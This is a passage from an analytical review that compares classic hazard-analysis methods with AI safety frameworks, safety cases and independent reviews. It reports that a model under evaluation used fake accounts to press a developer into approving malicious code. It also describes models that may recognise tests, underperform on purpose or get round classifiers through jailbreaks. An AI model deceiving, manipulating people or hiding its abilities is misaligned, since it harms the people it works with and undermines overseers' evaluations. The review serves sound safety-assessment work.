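| Readings reach the model late | Yes | Yes, together with the doctors' oversight | Yes, as delayed feedback |
| A late delivery from the pharmacy is enough to delay treatment | Only if the pharmacy is on the list of parts | Yes | Yes, if the diagram includes the pharmacy |
| Infants get needless antibiotics | Yes, as an effect of false alarms | Only in a second tree | Yes, as a hazard |
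| Training data reflect doctors' existing suspicions | Only if development steps are on the list | Only if analysts look for the causes of M | Yes |
| Silence falsely reassures the doctor | Unlikely | Only if analysts question independence | Yes |
| How often harm will occur | Rough ratings | Yes, with good data | No |

STPA does well in this table partly because Rismani and colleagues applied it to the model's development as well as its use. An FMEA could have had the same scope. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe FMEA as a method for products or processes, so an analyst could list "choose the training data" as a step and consider how it might go wrong. Hindsight also affects the comparison, because anyone who already knows that silence can mislead a doctor could easily add it to the fault tree. The example shows which questions each method prompts, but it would take experiments to find out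 how often real analysts would answer them well.

The methods differ most in how they treat harm that occurs without a failure. FMEA analysts start with failures, so they have to stretch the meaning of "failure" to record a scenario that contains none. Slides published by INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, assign FMEA to events that make a system unreliable but not unsafe, and STPA to unsafe events in which nothing is unreliable. This division leaves out events that are both unreliable and unsafe, such as the late readings in the FMEA.

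STPA's weakness in this example is that it identifies 33 unsafe control actions without estimating how likely any of them is. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to, which would put every route to an infant's death near the top. A guide to STPA from VTT, the Finnish research centre where Teikari wrote his review, covers prioritising as an extension to the basic steps. A hospital that could afford only three improvements would find the fault tree more useful, if it trusted the probabilities.

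### Where AI strains the methods

The sepsis model is an easy case because it has advantages that many AI systems lack. Its developers describe it as a logistic regression (Rismani and colleagues call it linear), a formula that gives each input a weight, so doctors can see which inputs raised a score. Medical experts judged these explanations clinically relevant. The model's only output is a number, and nobody disputes that the death of an infant is a loss.

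A large neural network has no identifiable part that recognises an infection or a violent picture. Analysts therefore can't give each part a function, as FMEA requires, and a fault tree has to stop at a basic event such as "the model misses the infection". With STPA, analysts can draw the network as a controller with a process model, but they still can't read what the process model contains. People who worked with such models told Rismani and colleagues that they could see little of what the models had learned and had little control over it. The team therefore analysed the work that people do around a model, such as choosing its data and setting its filters, where someone could act on the findings.

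All three methods also depend on analysts knowing what the system can do. If the hospital retrained the sepsis model on another ward's infants, the 50% in the fault tree might no longer hold. The problem can be worse with a generative model, because an update may give it untested abilities, each of which might amount to a command missing from the control structure. Rismani and colleagues reasonably advise repeating the analysis as the product changes, but this works only if somebody notices the new ability in time.

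A list of failure modes is hard to finish when a system's outputs are open-ended. An image generator, for example, can produce almost any picture. When Rismani and colleagues studied such generators, they found that "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary for their analysis, and narrowed it to a filmmaker producing a storyboard for a client. They could then examine particular decisions, such as which prompts to enter and whether to publish the result. But the narrow boundary left other uses unexamined, and a company that releases an image generator to the public can't consider just one use.

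People also disagree about what counts as harm. The losses in the image generator study include loss of creativity and loss of diversity. An FMEA team could not rate the severity of either from 1 to 5 without first agreeing on, for example, whose creativity matters and how much. In STPA, the disagreement comes up in the first step, when stakeholders name the losses. Rismani and colleagues argue that this makes omissions visible and open to challenge, but accept that it cannot ensure an analyst is thorough.

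### What PHASE keeps and changes

PHASE, an adaptation of STPA by Rismani and colleagues, keeps STPA's four steps and nearly all its vocabulary. The third step, on unsafe control actions, needed the least change, although the team found that whether a command is unsafe often depends more on its social setting than on its timing.

The largest changes are in the first step. Analysts using PHASE look for losses of performance and for social harms, such as loss of justice or privacy, as well as deaths and damage. They use published taxonomies for ideas, and draw boundaries around the processes of developing and using a model instead of around the model. In the second step, they may draw more than one control structure, as the team did for the sepsis alarm. In the fourth step, they look for losses that arise because a system's capabilities have changed faster than its safeguards.

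The STPA handbook already contains, in a general form, several of the adaptations that Rismani and colleagues present as their contribution. In the handbook, Leveson and Thomas let analysts consider any loss that stakeholders find unacceptable, including the leak of sensitive information. They treat people and organisations as controllers, and devote a chapter to organisational analysis. Their list of causes includes a control algorithm that "becomes inadequate over time due to changes or degradation". MIT engineers, including Leveson and Thomas, have also used STPA at the US Department of Veterans Affairs to examine health information technology, a field that includes software that supports clinical decisions. PHASE adds templates, explicit reminders and examples from machine learning. These could well help an analyst who has never worked in safety engineering, though that doesn't mean they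 lead to additional findings.

The three case studies are evidence that STPA works on AI systems, but only indirect evidence for PHASE, because the team carried them out with STPA and derived PHASE from the experience. In the account of the image generators, the team writes that it followed STPA's original steps and did not alter them to uncover social and ethical risks.

The systems analysed are quite different kinds of AI. The one after the sepsis model was an automatic insulin system in Canada, still at the research stage, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error how much insulin each patient needs. The lead author worked on it with two specialists over several months. In analysing the device itself, they found 17 unsafe control actions, all of which involved too much or too little insulin. None directly raised a social or ethical risk. They found such risks when they looked at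 the algorithm's design. A narrow training environment might leave out some groups of patients and lead to poor doses for them, and a badly chosen reward could favour a quick drop in blood sugar over the patient's long-term health. Looking at patient care, they found that doctors might prescribe the device to unsuitable patients and that carers might misread its alerts.

For the image generators, the lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants. The team then found 22 unsafe control actions in the preparation of training data, 16 in combining the model with its safety filters, and nine in a filmmaker's use of the product. Many involved poor coordination between teams, such as safety requirements that arrive after the product team has filtered the data. Each of the three parts took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, not counting the interviews and the workshop,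 so the method is practical for a company but not quick.

These case studies did not compare PHASE with another method, although an earlier comparison of FMEA and STPA on text-to-image models had encouraged the team to build on STPA. Nobody spent the same number of hours analysing the sepsis model or the insulin system with FMEA or FTA, so we can't tell which findings those methods would have missed. The lead author carried out or led every analysis, and co-authors and subject experts checked the results. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' views affect what they find, and suggest having several people carry out PHASE separately and compare their lists.

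They tried the guideline on students in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems, and introduced it at workshops. They write that the student pilot helped them "validate and improve" PHASE, and that they revised its wording as a result. They do not report how many students took part, what hazards the students found or how long the work took. The pilot may have made PHASE easier to follow, but without those results we can't tell whether it helped students find hazards they would otherwise have missed.

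## How AI-specific frameworks work and which of their parts are new

PHASE keeps nearly all of STPA, so it is a poor guide to what a framework written for AI from the start might add. Risk taxonomies, frontier safety frameworks and AI versions of probabilistic risk assessment depart further from the older methods, though most of their parts still have older counterparts. The new parts mostly concern two difficulties: before training a model, developers can't be sure what it will be able to do, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

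### Risk taxonomies as checklists

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue that a team can use as a checklist. Each entry describes either a source of risk from general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, or a measure that reduces risk. It notes that some standards use "hazard" for essentially what it calls a risk source.

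Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent, a model that can take actions by itself, to book appointments. The safety team starts with a description of the agent, a list of its permissions and the catalogue. For each risk source in the catalogue, the team asks whether it could arise in this hospital and, if so, writes down how. When they reach the entries on deception, they might ask whether the agent could tell a patient that an appointment exists when it doesn't. For each risk that applies, the team estimates how likely and how bad it is, picks measures to address it (the catalogue marks the experimental ones) and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The result is a list of the hospital's own hazards with a measure for each.

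As with the batched readings on the sepsis ward, a general catalogue can't replace knowledge of the particular hospital. The team would have to study the booking software to learn, for example, that it returns the same message for a full clinic as for a successful booking, and a hurried team could mark deception as considered without doing so.

Like Koessler and Schuett, Gipiškis and colleagues are cautious about incomplete lists. They treat checklists as one tool among several, to be used alongside experienced specialists who know about past incidents. They consider the hardest step to be, arguably, deciding which risks are acceptable. Engineers in a mature industry may only have to look up a limit in a standard that legislators have approved, but no such limit exists for the newest general-purpose models.

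### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers of the most advanced models have set their own limits, mostly on what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards. Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026, and it was still the newest edition in September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The framework covers only severe harm from highly capable models and leaves other risks to the company's general AI principles. It would not apply to the sepsis algorithm, even if the algorithm's warnings came very late.

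**Choosing the capabilities.** Google's framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. The choice of capabilities is based on a threat model, which describes how a person, or the model itself, could use a capability to cause harm.

**Setting the thresholds.** Google defines five critical capability levels, with at least one for each area. At these levels, a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the cyberattack level if it gives attackers enough extra help, compared with having no generative AI, to cause harm on a severe scale. It reaches one of the two research levels if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. Version 3.1 also adds lower "tracked" levels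 for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google sets an alert threshold just below each critical level to flag models that may reach that level before the next scheduled assessment.

**Testing the model.** The cyberattack chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers, in order, threat models, an assessment against the critical level, elicitation (getting the model to show the most it can do) and independent external testing. The weapons chapter also considers whether the model might recognise a test or underperform on purpose.

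**Applying safeguards.** Google's safeguards include interventions while the model runs, account monitoring, and a trusted-access programme. Its staff test whether the safeguards cover the dangerous requests and withstand jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round them. A company can also restrict a model's release. Google said at the end of September that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

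The output is a decision about whether to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards. This decision can be no more reliable than the tests, which are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If testers try 300 times to get help with an attack and fail every time, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of attempts would succeed, provided their attempts resemble those of real attackers. This is because a 1% success rate would produce 300 failures in a row only about 5% of the time. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts might still succeed up to about 100 times. The calculation doesn't apply if attackers know a trick that the testers never thought of.

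The thresholds are also open to interpretation. One of Google's depends on whether AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "substantially". Anthropic, another leading developer, has already faced a similar problem. The non-profit evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 2026 models were low, but its reviewers thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

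A company can also rewrite its own policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility. Flexibility is useful when the science changes every few months, and Google has issued four editions of its framework in 23 months. But outsiders have less reason to rely on a limit that the company can change for itself.

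### How the hazards get onto the list

A more basic weakness is that capability tests look only for dangers that someone has already chosen to test for. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that company frameworks use narrow threat models, often about misuse and a few technical abilities, and overlook risks that arise when several abilities or AI systems interact. They also find that many current approaches to AI risk lack a systematic way to explore which features of a system could enable hazards. Ziosi and colleagues similarly found little use of established hazard analysis in frontier AI.

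Google's latest edition partly addresses the criticism. Rijo describes a five-stage process that starts with risk identification, and in its change log, Google promises more detail on risk management. Google has also given misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, a firmer place in the framework after treating it as exploratory. These are improvements, but how systematic risk identification is depends on the instructions for carrying it out. At this stage an STPA analyst has to work through every command in the diagram, while a team told to "consider emerging risks" could finish after a brief discussion.

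Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a numbered claim that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. Stating this openly usefully lets critics look for a counterexample. The claim takes up only about two of the report's 186 pages, though most of the other claims depend on it. If Anthropic has left out a way for its models to cause a catastrophe, evidence about the ways it did consider won't help much.

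### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues propose to fill the gap by adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI. The method became prominent in the Apollo programme and spread to nuclear power, where engineers use it to identify sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core and to estimate how probable they are. The AI version keeps the estimates of likelihood and severity, the causal chains and the practice of recording uncertainties. It adds a way of searching for hazards that starts with a taxonomy of AI systems.

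The taxonomy has four top-level categories. Three describe the system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, and its affordances, which are the inputs, connections and surroundings that let it act. The fourth covers what the system might harm, from individuals to the biosphere. Each category divides into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues do not regard the lowest levels as complete, so assessors have to add hazards relevant to their own system. They can take ideas from incident databases, the MIT repository and catalogues from other fields.

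The hospital's booking agent can illustrate the steps. The first is to go through the aspects and ask what each could make possible. In an example that Wisakanto and colleagues give, assessors take "phishing" from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' techniques, and enter an AI-driven version under knowledge of psychology. They then apply three kinds of analysis:

- In bottleneck analysis, they suppose that one aspect reaches the highest level plausible for this system while the others stay fixed. If the agent understood people's habits and worries extremely well, could an attacker use it to trick a nurse into giving up a password?
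- In competence-incompetence analysis, they look for harm from the agent doing something unwanted well, such as writing a persuasive fake message, and from doing something wanted badly, such as sending one patient's details to another with a similar name.
- In interaction analysis, they combine aspects. A persuasive agent that can also read the appointments calendar could mention a real meeting in its fake message.

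In the second step, assessors trace each hazard from the system feature where it starts to the people it harms. In the third, they estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. Because there are few records of similar failures, they choose from broad bands, which may each cover a factor of ten, and note their reasons. A workbook then combines the results into a report card, which decision-makers compare with the level of risk they are willing to accept.

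Broad probability bands reflect assessors' uncertainty, but the range widens quickly when the bands are multiplied. Suppose the team puts the chance that somebody attempts the phishing attack within a year at 10–100%, the chance that a nurse falls for it at 1–10%, and the chance that the hospital then loses its records long enough to harm a patient at 1–10%. The combined chance is then between 0.001% and 1%, a thousandfold range. A hospital willing to accept a risk of 0.1% would not know whether it had met its limit. Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures, which Wisakanto and colleagues cite as a successful use of probability, depends on far better data.

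They knowingly give up precision for breadth, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This seems sensible for finding hazards, but it is less reassuring when a company has to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The taxonomy and the bands therefore need separate trials. Assessors could use the taxonomy to find hazards and then analyse them with fault trees or STPA instead of the bands. If this hybrid found hazards that other methods missed, the taxonomy search would probably be the reason.

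### AI safety cases and METR's review

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written them for decades. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about Anthropic's AI models, as practice for future obligations under the company's own policy. It concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

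Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covers misalignment, automated research and weapons, develops the approach further. The part on misalignment has eight main claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It also argues that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is very unlikely, citing experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. In further claims, it argues that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if a model were misaligned. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, the misalignment rating rose from "very low" in the pilot, which covered earlier models, to "low".

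Several claims in this safety case back each other up, so Wisakanto and colleagues' objection that one failed claim can bring down a whole case is too harsh here. A catastrophe would require a model that is capable of causing it, inclined to cause it and not stopped in time. In a fault tree, these would be three events under an AND gate, so evidence against any one of them lowers the estimated risk.

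Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

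It matters which claim supports the conclusion that risk is low, because that claim may not hold for the next model. For example, a developer might put the chance that its model is capable of a catastrophe at 2%, the chance that such a model is inclined to cause one at 10%, and the chance that safeguards then fail at 30%. The product is 0.06%. A reviewer who accepts the first figure but puts the others at 50% and 60% gets 0.6%, and both might call their results low. If a later model certainly has the capability, the developer's estimate rises to 3% and the reviewer's to 30%, so their agreement about the old model is no guide to the new one.

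Jurkovic and colleagues also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This criticism is more serious, since users learn very little from a method that nearly always reports low risk. Suppose an assessment reports low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A reader who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the risk was high should still think there is a 17% chance after reading a "low" verdict. The silent sepsis alarm was more informative because it roughly halved the doctor's estimate.

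The review had limits. METR described it as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or prevented its publication, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The internal version contained evidence that the public lacked, including examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

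Earlier reviews had found similar gaps between conclusions and arguments. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's February report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. Some of the faults were ordinary ones, such as surveying too few staff and counting a missing answer as a "no". The argument also had a gap in hazard identification because it did not consider that AI might speed up research considerably before automating it fully. Anthropic has since revised its threshold for automated AI research. A careful safety engineer with no special knowledge of AI might have caught the survey problems, but noticing the missing scenario probably took someone who understood how AI companies work.

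METR had much better access in the autumn, when it studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help its competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

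### The counterparts side by side

| AI-specific part | Nearest older counterpart | What they share | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Risk acceptance criterion, such as aviation's one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | A line, drawn in advance, that triggers action | The threshold concerns what a model can do; the criterion concerns how often harm may happen |
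| Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave | Adversarial testing, such as hiring hackers to break into a bank's network | Testers attack a system before a real attacker does | Almost any text can be an attack, and the model may notice the test |
| AI safety case | Safety cases for nuclear plants and railways | Claims, arguments and evidence that others can challenge | The AI argument has to cover inclinations that nobody can inspect directly |
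| Risk taxonomy | Hazard checklist | A reminder of what experience or research has already turned up | AI lists include many harms to society and many that have not happened yet |
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | Probabilistic risk assessment for reactors | Causal chains with a likelihood and a severity | A taxonomy guides the search, and broad bands replace failure statistics |

The resemblance is closest for red teaming, which AI companies took from computer security along with practices such as bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each weakness they find. Anthropic runs such bounties, and in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. The method would test the company's classifiers, programs that screen the model's conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's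 *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed in October, after a comparison between an automated system and bounties run from April to September on the biological classifiers. Automation may let the company search far more widely, but the aim is still to find weaknesses before attackers do, as in computer security.

Capability thresholds differ from conventional acceptance criteria more than the table might suggest. An airline can meet its criterion by making failures rarer, regardless of what the aircraft can do. A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold usually doesn't want to make the model less capable, so it adds safeguards and must then argue separately that they are strong enough. A conventional acceptance criterion would help most in that argument, but Gipiškis and colleagues point out that there is none to look up for AI.

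### What has no close counterpart

Developers of a large model discover much of what it can do only after training it, and may discover more after its release, whereas engineers who design a pump know what it is for. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Google sets alert thresholds because of the same uncertainty. Drug development is partly similar, because chemists can't determine a drug's side effects from its formula and doctors have to test it on people in stages. But a model can gain new capabilities when someone connects it to the internet, and a drug doesn't change in this way.

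The possibility that a model will behave differently under test is harder to match to an older hazard. Volkswagen's diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, but engineers had written that software and investigators could look for it. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, and nobody can simply read through its network to check. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, and its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the company's alignment assessment.

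A disagreement between Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it is to interpret good behaviour in a test. During an AISI evaluation, the model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the newer models had been trained better or had realised that they were being tested. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, but both would produce the same good behaviour in the test.

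Answering such a question requires experiments on the model, for example making the test look more realistic and seeing whether behaviour changes. Checklists, fault trees and control diagrams cannot settle it. These experiments have the strongest claim to be new, because they supply evidence that the older procedures would need but were not designed to collect.

### Could the older methods do the job?

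Wisakanto and colleagues argue for new methods by comparing an AI system with an electricity grid. Engineers can draw the grid's generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each fails and combine the figures. They can't break a neural network down this way, and an advanced system might fail in a way that no diagram shows. The paper says that, for a traditional risk assessor, modelling modern AI is like modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation.

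This argument is persuasive against the methods they name, fault trees, reliability block diagrams and calculations of the average time between failures. It is less persuasive against STPA, which analysts can use to find hazards that arise when every component works. Wisakanto and colleagues' distinction between harm from competence and harm from incompetence is valuable, but STPA analysts already have to consider commands carried out perfectly in the wrong circumstances.

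Risk analysis dealt with intelligent opponents before AI-specific frameworks existed. Security specialists assume that attackers will look for whatever the designers overlooked. Wisakanto and colleagues draw on this tradition when they recommend the hackers' catalogue, and they also mention UN R155, a vehicle security regulation under which manufacturers analyse threats and assign likelihoods to them. These methods fit less well when the possible opponent is the AI system itself, because carmakers don't have to treat the car as a possible attacker. The closest older problem is probably the disloyal employee, who also has legitimate access and behaves well when watched.

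The older methods do best once a model has a definite job. The hospital knows which commands its booking agent can give and what information comes back, so an analyst can ask what happens if the agent cancels an appointment that a patient still needs. The answer doesn't depend on why the network might cancel it. FMEA could also be useful for the safeguards around a model, because their functions are known. The blogger at ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it had not noticed earlier. An FMEA team would list each classifier, ask how it could fail and rate how likely anyone would be to notice.

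The case for new methods is stronger while a developer is still deciding whether to release a general-purpose model. Nobody can yet draw the control structure, because thousands of customers will later connect the model to their own tools and give it tasks the developer never thought of. Capability tests can at least show which commands the model might be able to carry out. Analysts could then use the results to apply STPA or FMEA to the most dangerous uses, although they would still miss any ability the tests had failed to reveal.

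## How to measure what a method misses

Nobody has a complete list of the hazards in a real system, so researchers can only measure what a method misses against an imperfect standard. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and warn that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees completeness.

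An analysis can still be complete relative to some criterion. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, says any decent method comes with a test for this, and finds it odd that people call completeness impossible. An STPA team, for example, can check that it has applied all four forms of unsafe control action to every command in its diagram. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, similarly wants analysts to know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. These checks are worth making, but they can't reveal a hazard outside the criterion, such as one involving the nurses the sepsis analysts left out of their diagram.

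### Substitutes for the full list

One option is to have several analysts examine the same system with different methods, then treat everything they find as the full list of hazards. That list leaves out any hazard that everyone missed, so every method looks better than it is. The scores also depend on who else took part. An analyst who found 22 of 30 pooled hazards would score 73%, but the same work would score 55% if another method added ten more, whether or not those ten were real.

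Experts can instead write a reference list of hazards, which Sulaman and colleagues suggest as a benchmark for future comparisons. The experts will tend to list the hazards they were trained to look for, so methods that resemble theirs will do well. If an analyst uses a new method and finds a real hazard that the experts overlooked, the researchers will count it as a false alarm and could give the method a lower score, even though such a finding would be a reason to use it.

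Researchers who plant hazards in a test system know exactly how many there are to find. In the sepsis system's design, for example, they could swap the units of one reading or delete the message that tells doctors a sensor is offline. But people can plant only hazards they have already thought of, and a deleted message is much easier to plant than a doctor's gradual loss of vigilance. Planted hazards therefore probably favour methods like FMEA, whose users look for parts that have gone wrong. Software engineers have a similar worry about planted defects. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, Walia and Carver (2008) argue that estimates tested on documents with known defects also needed to be tested on defects that arose naturally.

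Checking an analysis against later accidents relies least on anyone's opinion, but accidents reveal only some hazards. Caseley, Guerra and Froome point out in *Measuring Hazard Identification* that the accident record may be incomplete even after a system has gone out of service. Analysts also get no credit for a hazard that engineers find and remove, because no accident follows. Records of AI failures share these limits, and also depend on somebody noticing and reporting the failure.

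### Recall, coverage and false alarms

Suppose experts write 50 possible hazards of the sepsis system on cards, and agree that 20 are real and 30 are not. An analyst picks out 18 cards as real hazards and is right about 15 of them. She has 15 hits, five misses, three false alarms and 27 correct rejections.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, also called the hit rate | Hits ÷ all real hazards = 15 ÷ 20 | 75% |
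| False alarm rate | False alarms ÷ all cards that are not hazards = 3 ÷ 30 | 10% |
| Share of her findings that are false | False alarms ÷ everything she picked = 3 ÷ 18 | 17% |

Coverage of hazard types shows which kinds of hazard were missed. If the 20 real hazards were 12 equipment faults, five misunderstandings and three leaks of patient data, the analyst might have found all 12 faults, three misunderstandings and no leaks. Her recall would be 75%, but she would have covered only two of the three types. A hospital could cover the leaks by adding a privacy review. If the five misses were instead spread evenly over the types, they would suggest that she needed more time.

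Recall alone rewards people who call everything a hazard. The Matthews correlation coefficient avoids this by using all four counts:

(hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) ÷ √[(hits + false alarms) × (hits + misses) × (correct rejections + false alarms) × (correct rejections + misses)]

The coefficient is −1 if every answer is wrong, 0 if the answers are no better than chance, and 1 if every answer is right. This analyst's coefficient is (15 × 27 − 3 × 5) ÷ √(18 × 20 × 30 × 32), or 0.66. A colleague who picked 45 cards, including all 20 real hazards, would have a recall of 100% but a coefficient of only 0.27.

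The coefficient and the false alarm rate share a weakness because both depend on the number of correct rejections. An ordinary hazard analysis has no fixed set of cards, so there is no natural count of the things an analyst rightly left out. Researchers who supply a list can change the score by padding it. If the experts added 450 absurd cards and the analyst rejected them all, her false alarm rate would drop from 10% to 0.6% and her coefficient would rise to 0.78, though she had found nothing more. For open-ended analyses, the share of findings that are false is the safer measure.

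Some studies use the same words for different ratios. Caseley and colleagues describe three formulas from earlier experiments by Suokas. His "reliability" is the share of the pooled hazards that one team found, which is a kind of recall. His "coverage" counts only hazards of the kind that the method's users search for, and his "validity" is the share of hazards in accident reports that the users found. HAZOP scored 89% for coverage and 71% for validity. The coverage formula favors narrow methods, because users who look for only one kind of hazard can score 100% by finding every hazard of that kind.

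### Agreement between analysts and over time

Reliability between analysts measures how similar two people's results are. If two analysts list 15 hazards each and ten are on both lists, they have found 20 different hazards and agree on half of them. Reliability over time is the same comparison between two lists that one analyst makes of the same system some weeks apart.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) measured how consistent analysts were with themselves and with each other when using three methods of analysing accidents after they happen. Thirty safety specialists analysed a fatal collision between an automated Uber car and a pedestrian, and did so again four weeks later. The average Matthews coefficient between each person's two attempts was just under 0.5 for all three methods. Between different people, the typical coefficient was 0.49 for STAMP-CAST, which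 uses the same accident model as STPA, and 0.31 and 0.34 for the other two. The participants had an easier job than real investigators, because the researchers gave them the contributory factors and they only had to sort, classify or connect them. Agreement about which factors to list might well be lower.

Specialists disagree about how much this matters. In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* (Salmon, Read and colleagues, 2020), Neville Stanton argues that a profession that can't show its methods are reliable and valid won't be taken seriously. Paul Salmon replies, in effect, that disagreement between analysts can be useful. His teams combine analyses by front-line staff, managers and regulators, who see different parts of a system, and get a fuller result than any one group could produce.

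The arithmetic supports Salmon up to a point. If two analysts each find 12 of 20 hazards, together they find 12 if they agree completely and about 17 if their findings are independent. But *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* objects that their mistakes add up too. A team with low agreement therefore needs someone to remove the false alarms. Low agreement is a bigger problem for a company that can afford only one analyst, because what it learns will depend heavily on whom it hires.

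### FMEA and STPA on the same braking system

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on a system that uses radar and a camera to detect obstacles in front of a car. It warns the driver and, if the driver does not respond, brakes by itself. One of the researchers had already analysed the system with STPA and found 22 hazards. Another, who had not seen those results, used FMEA on the same documents and found 21. The first then matched the two lists, and the second checked the matches and added one.

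Both their table of matches and their summary diagram contain 30 distinct hazards, but they divide them differently:

| | Only STPA | Both | Only FMEA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of matches | 11 | 11 | 8 | 30 |
| Summary diagram | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |

The difference arises because two of the STPA hazards are broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each. For example, one STPA hazard is a wrong or missing calculation of the vehicle's status and the chance of collision. The FMEA list has separate entries for a wrong collision probability and a wrong speed for the object ahead. As a result, 11 STPA hazards match 13 FMEA hazards. The diagram subtracts 13 from both totals, so it shows nine unmatched STPA hazards when there are 11.

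The table is more reliable. The percentages that Sulaman and colleagues give for types of hazard also fit it. They report that 18% of the STPA-only hazards involve interactions between components, which matches two out of 11 but no whole number out of nine. Measured against the pool of 30, STPA's recall is 73%. FMEA's is 63%, because its 21 hazards count as 19 in STPA's units.

Three of the STPA-only hazards involve the car braking unnecessarily. The FMEA-only hazards include an attacker imitating one of the car's sensors. Five of those eight have the highest severity rating. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods complemented each other and found broadly similar types of hazard, though STPA gave more detailed causes.

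The lead of three hazards is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because only one analyst used each method, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years' experience in industry, while the STPA analyst had five years in research. They did not measure their time precisely, but estimated afterwards that they had spent about the same.

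### Estimating what both analysts missed

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they have not caught. They catch some fish, mark them and let them go, then catch some more and see how many have marks. If half the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half the population. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the technique to an 1896 study of fish in a Danish fjord. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

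Two hazard analyses can stand in for the two catches. If they find n1 and n2 hazards, with m in common, the estimated total is:

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

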